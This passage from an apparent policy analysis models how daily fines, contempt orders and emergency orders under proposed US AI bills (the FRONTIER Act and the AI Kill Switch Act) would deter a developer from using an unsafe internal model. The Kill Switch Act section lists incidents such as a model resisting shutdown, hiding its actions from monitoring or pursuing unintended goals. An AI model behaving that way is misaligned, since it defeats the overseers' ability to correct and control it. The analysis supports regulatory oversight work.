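The four schedules are $1 million a day, $10 million a day, $1 million a day doubling every week, and 5% of daily revenue. The 5% rate is the EU's ceiling for large platforms and comes to $9.25 million a day here. The count of days starts when the auditor reports.

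The developer's gain is harder to estimate because the model brings in no revenue itself. Its value is that the next product may arrive sooner. If each day of internal use brings the next release forward by a day, the earlier estimates for a month's head start imply a gain of between $0.9 million and $57 million a day. Neither figure includes the value of a research lead that lasts beyond the next release.

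| | After 30 days | After 60 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million a day | $30 million | $60 million | $90 million |
| $10 million a day | $300 million | $600 million | $900 million |
| $1 million a day, doubling weekly | $137 million | $2.8 billion | $53.2 billion |
| The same, capped at $64 million a day | $137 million | $1.6 billion | $3.5 billion |
| 5% of daily revenue | $278 million | $555 million | $833 million |
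| Developer's gain, low estimate | $27 million | $54 million | $81 million |
| Developer's gain, high estimate | $1.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $5.1 billion |

The doubling fine totals $7 million in the first week and $14 million in the second, so *n* full weeks cost 7 × (2ⁿ − 1) million dollars. Four weeks cost $105 million, and two more days at $16 million each bring the 30-day total to $137 million. The flat fine of $10 million a day costs the developer more in total until day 42.

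### The day on which stopping becomes cheaper

The developer will stop once the next day's expected fine exceeds the next day's gain from continuing the breach. Because the auditor has already found the breach, the expected fine depends on the chance that the government acts on the report instead of the chance of detection.

In the favourable case for the regulator, the government is certain to act and half of the fine remains after settlement, as New Jersey's limit on discounts would guarantee, so the developer expects to pay 50% of it. In the unfavourable case, the government has a 50% chance of acting and 10% of the fine remains, so the developer expects to pay 5%. That 10% is roughly the share that remained in ASARCO's case, counting its environmental projects.

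| | Low gain, pays 50% | Low gain, pays 5% | High gain, pays 50% | High gain, pays 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily fine needed | $1.8 million | $18 million | $114 million | $1.14 billion |
| $1 million a day | Never | Never | Never | Never |
| $10 million a day | Day 1 | Never | Never | Never |
| $1 million a day, doubling weekly | Day 8 | Day 36 | Day 50 | Day 78 |
| The same, capped at $64 million a day | Day 8 | Day 36 | Never | Never |
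| 5% of daily revenue | Day 1 | Never | Never | Never |

Unlike the flat fines, an uncapped doubling fine always stops the developer eventually, but it can take so long that the developer still profits. In the high case with 50% payment, the developer stops on day 50, after gaining $2.8 billion and running up an expected fine of about $440 million, which leaves it $2.3 billion ahead.

### How much each guess matters

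Under the doubling schedule, a twofold error in any of these guesses moves the stopping day by a week. The two estimates of the gain differ by a factor of 63, which moves it by six weeks, and the difference between paying 50% and 5% of the fine moves it by four. If the developer paid only 3% of the fine after settlement, as with ASARCO's cash penalty, and the government had an even chance of acting, the developer would stop on day 43 for the low gain and day 85 for the high one.

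The opening rate works the same way. If the fine opened at $8 million instead of $1 million, the developer would stop three weeks sooner, which in the high case with 50% payment means day 29 instead of day 50.

The start date matters about as much. If the count began only when the government gave notice, 30 days after the auditor's report, the developer would have another month without fines, worth $27 million to $1.7 billion. If the count began on the first day of use, 30 days before the report, every stopping day in the doubling row would come 30 days sooner, so the developer would stop at once in the easiest case and on day 48 in the hardest.

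Counting fines from the first day of a breach also affects the decision to start using the model. The FRONTIER Act requires a report from the licensed verifier at least every six months, so a breach that begins at a random time would continue for three months on average before the next report. Suppose the verifier then has a 50% chance of finding it and settlement halves the fine. A flat fine of $10 million a day, counted from the first day, has an expected cost of $225 million for those 90 days. That exceeds the low gain of $81 million but is far below the high gain of $5.1 billion. If the count starts with the report, the expected cost for those 90 days is zero.

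### A doubling fine in Yonkers

The best real test of a doubling fine came in 1988, when a federal judge ordered the city of Yonkers, New York, to pass a housing law it had promised in a desegregation settlement. The fine for refusing started at $100 and doubled daily. By the U.S. Supreme Court's figures, the total would have passed $1 million by day 14 and $26 billion by day 28. It would have used up the city's $337 million operating budget after 22 days, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Appeals Court Delays Fines, Jail Terms in Bitter Yonkers Housing Bias Conflict* (1988).

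An appeals court capped the fine at $1 million a day. The council gave in on September 9, when the daily fine was approaching that cap, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Spallone v. United States* (1990). Eight months earlier, the threat of bankrupting fines had been enough to make the city obey a different order.

Yonkers's budget was about $923,000 a day, so the cap was slightly more than the city's daily spending. The equivalent cap for the invented developer would be about $200 million a day, ten times the largest fine in the AI bills. That cap would stop the developer in every case except the one with a high gain and 5% payment.

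Yonkers is still only one case. The Supreme Court had just refused to suspend the city's fine, so the council had nearly run out of legal options, as Microsoft had when it gave in. The city also earned no money by holding out, whereas a developer would.

### How the fine would fail, and the signs

A developer could use the model heavily for a month and switch it off a week after the auditor's report. The developer would owe $7 million under the doubling schedule and keep all the code and training data the model had produced. A regulator would see breaches repeatedly end just before a notice or a rate increase. Adding a fixed charge for each breach would make short violations more expensive.

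If the developer has budgeted for the fine, it will pay on time while its usage logs show no change, much as Apple made its ten Dutch payments. Its accounts may also show that it plans to keep paying. US accounting rules require a company to record a probable loss that it can estimate, and a flat daily fine is easy to estimate. Setting aside money for next quarter's fines would mean that managers expect to keep violating the rule.

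The uncapped doubling fine would probably fail first in court. After 90 days, the total exceeds three quarters of the developer's yearly revenue, and the fine is growing by $4.1 billion a day, about 22 times the company's daily revenue. Judges are used to much smaller sums. When the D.C. Circuit reviewed Twitter's fine, it compared it with fines of $25,000 a day for a company earning $190 million a year and $50,000 a day for multi-billion-dollar banks. An early sign of trouble would be government lawyers offering deeper discounts as the total climbs, because the expected payment would then stop rising and later days would add no pressure.

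The developer might also move the work, as firms in China with affiliates elsewhere may have done. It might transfer the model to a foreign subsidiary or ask a partner to run the same experiments. The FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to update its registration whenever a frontier model changes owner, so a run of transfers soon after an audit would be a warning sign. A sudden rise in the computing power that affiliates buy abroad would be another.

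Under-reporting is the hardest failure to detect. The regulator can compare the developer's own reports with those from victims, employees and auditors. If the developer files fewer reports while the others hold steady, it is probably hiding something. The bill also requires large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and requires verifiers to describe any material limit on their access. Vaguer summaries and more access limits would both be bad signs.

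### Orders to stop using the model

An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act could suspend all or some of the developer's internal use of the model. The Secretary of Commerce would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, and the auditor's finding alone would not be enough. Such a risk is a present or impending risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A verifier who concludes that the developer's model poses such a risk must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

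The order would block several workarounds that a fine leaves open. It binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helps them get around it. It covers modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, but it would not cover a model developed before the order arrived unless the Secretary named that model too. The order must describe any fix that would remove the danger, and the Secretary must lift it once the developer meets the stated conditions.

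The criminal penalties for wilfully disobeying an order also apply to anyone who directs the disobedience, so managers would risk prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation. These penalties don't apply to the ordinary duties, so managers who ignored the auditor's report would face no criminal charge under the bill unless the Secretary issued an order.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to maintain the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after an incident. Incidents include a model resisting a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that nobody intended, except during structured testing. The $20 million daily maximum applies only to disobeying an order, and other violations carry fines of up to $2 million a day.

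| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger for an order | Imminent catastrophic risk | An incident that has already happened |
| Model used only inside the company | Covered | Unclear |
| Later models trained on its outputs | Covered | Not mentioned |
| First answer to a developer's objection | Within 30 days of a request for a hearing | Within 5 days, and silence means refusal |
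| Who imposes the daily fine | A court, after the Attorney General sues | The department, after a hearing |
| Prison for disobedience | Up to ten years | None |

The Kill Switch Act is unclear about whether it covers models used only internally. A company qualifies if it offers a system to outsiders and earns at least $500 million a year from it, but the definition of a covered system depends only on the cost of the computing power used to develop it. The developer would argue that a model it does not sell is exempt. Any order against internal use would need a way to check compliance, and the bill lets the department do so through audits, system data or on-site inspections.

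If the department imposes the fine itself, it is likely to face the jury-trial objection that succeeded against the Securities and Exchange Commission. The bill does, however, list factors for setting the amount, including good faith and voluntary disclosure.

The Kill Switch Act was still in committee in late November, but its sponsor, Representative Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

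The government has already taken models offline without either law. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards on one of them. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month.

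The FRONTIER Act might prevent the government from doing this again. It would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The department could still argue that export controls are justified on other national security grounds.

### Measures that need no emergency

For an ordinary breach, a government lawyer could ask a judge to order the developer to install the safeguards or stop using the model. If the developer disobeyed, the judge could find it in contempt and set a daily fine that ends when it complies. The D.C. Circuit describes three steps: an order, a finding of contempt with a stated penalty for further disobedience, and collection if the disobedience continues. The government has to prove the disobedience by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases.

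If a statute has only a flat fine, a judge could add an escalating one through contempt. Judges can also raise the amount if the original fine isn't working. The Second Circuit (1993), another federal appeals court, approved an increase to $10,000 a day after the people being fined had paid smaller amounts for eight weeks, and it called their excessive-fines objection meritless. But the developer keeps its gains while the government argues for the first order.

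Personal liability could also influence managers who are willing to spend the company's money on fines. In Yonkers the judge fined each council member who voted against the housing law $500 a day and threatened them with jail. The Supreme Court later ruled that the judge should have tried fining the city alone first, because a court should use the least power that will work. The ruling also relied heavily on the members being elected legislators, so it would protect company managers less. A statute that threatened managers with prison for every breach might make them avoid learning about breaches. That is a reason to limit criminal charges to wilful disobedience of a clear order.

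A law can also make an audit a condition of operating. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would forbid developers to deploy an advanced model or publish its weights unless they were taking part in a federal evaluation programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That would not stop internal use. The FRONTIER Act's registration rule would cover internal use, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model without a current registration, but the penalty is only $10,000 a day.

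A drafter could combine these ideas by suspending a model's registration if an auditor's serious finding remains open after 30 days, and raising the penalty for using an unregistered model. The government would then have to prove only that the registration was suspended and that the model was still running. This would make the auditor very powerful, so the developer would need a quick appeal. The effect would also depend on what the auditor checks. For a large developer outside the top tier, that is only whether it follows its own framework, as the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains.

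Exclusion from government contracts has a precedent in the Clean Air Act, which bars a company convicted of certain crimes from performing federal contracts at the offending facility until EPA certifies that it has fixed the problem. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to decide which AI systems their agencies buy, so a state could refuse to buy from a developer with an unresolved audit finding. But agencies that depend on one of a few suppliers may hesitate to drop it, and a developer that earns most of its money from businesses could accept the loss.

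### Whether large and certain fines would be enough

The arithmetic supports the view that fines alone can deter unsafe conduct. If the invented developer were certain to pay in full, a flat fine of just over $57 million a day would deter it even in the high case, and it could never gain by waiting. The paper mills also responded to quite small fines when the regulator could see nearly every violation.

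But $57 million a day is nearly three times the largest fine in any of the bills, and no environmental regulator has collected close to the full amount in its largest cases. A fine of $1 million a day, the Hawley-Blumenthal minimum, did not deter the invented developer in any column of the table, although Biometric Update judged it "high enough to bite even the sector's largest companies".

### Whether only an order can bind in a race

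A fine costs a developer money, which investors can replace, while an order makes it lose time against its competitors. That is why *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, calls the emergency power the "big stick" in a bill otherwise about visibility.

The best reply is that an order also has to be enforced. Nobody outside the company can see whether staff have stopped using an internal model, so the order works only if inspectors can check and the penalty for disobeying outweighs the gain. The FRONTIER Act's $10 million a day would not deter the developer in the high case, so compliance would depend mostly on the threat of prison and a court injunction. Officials will also be slow to use a power that can cut off a company's customers, and the law would not let them use it for missing safeguards unless a catastrophe was imminent. Daily fines could cover the many breaches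 that do not pose an imminent catastrophe.

### Whether heavy penalties could make AI less safe

In the example, the developer owes a fine only because it promised the safeguards. If its framework had not covered monitoring, the auditor would have had no breach to report. Heavy fines for broken promises therefore encourage developers to promise less, and the larger the fine, the more a developer saves by hiding a violation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that industry critics objected to the audits and data-sharing in the FRONTIER Act's predecessor.

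A drafter can address much of this without lowering the fine. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days, so developers could not write frameworks that promise nothing. The bill could also forgive most of the fine for breaches that developers report themselves and charge the full rate once an auditor has reported a breach. The fine would then penalize developers for continuing a breach rather than for admitting it. It is uncertain whether the minimum requirements would be strict enough to matter, because the department would write them after the bill passed.

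The objection about foreign rivals is harder to answer. If the developer stops using its model for two months to install safeguards, a lab beyond the reach of US law may catch up. However, the safety rule causes that delay, and a developer that obeys it pays no fine. Someone who thinks the delay isn't worth it should argue for a weaker rule, since a strong rule with a weak fine mainly holds back the developers that obey. In the race model, a one-sided fine backfired only when the rival would have been reckless anyway, and nobody knows how many foreign labs would be. A hacking model with no monitoring and an open internet connection is also easier for a foreign lab to steal.
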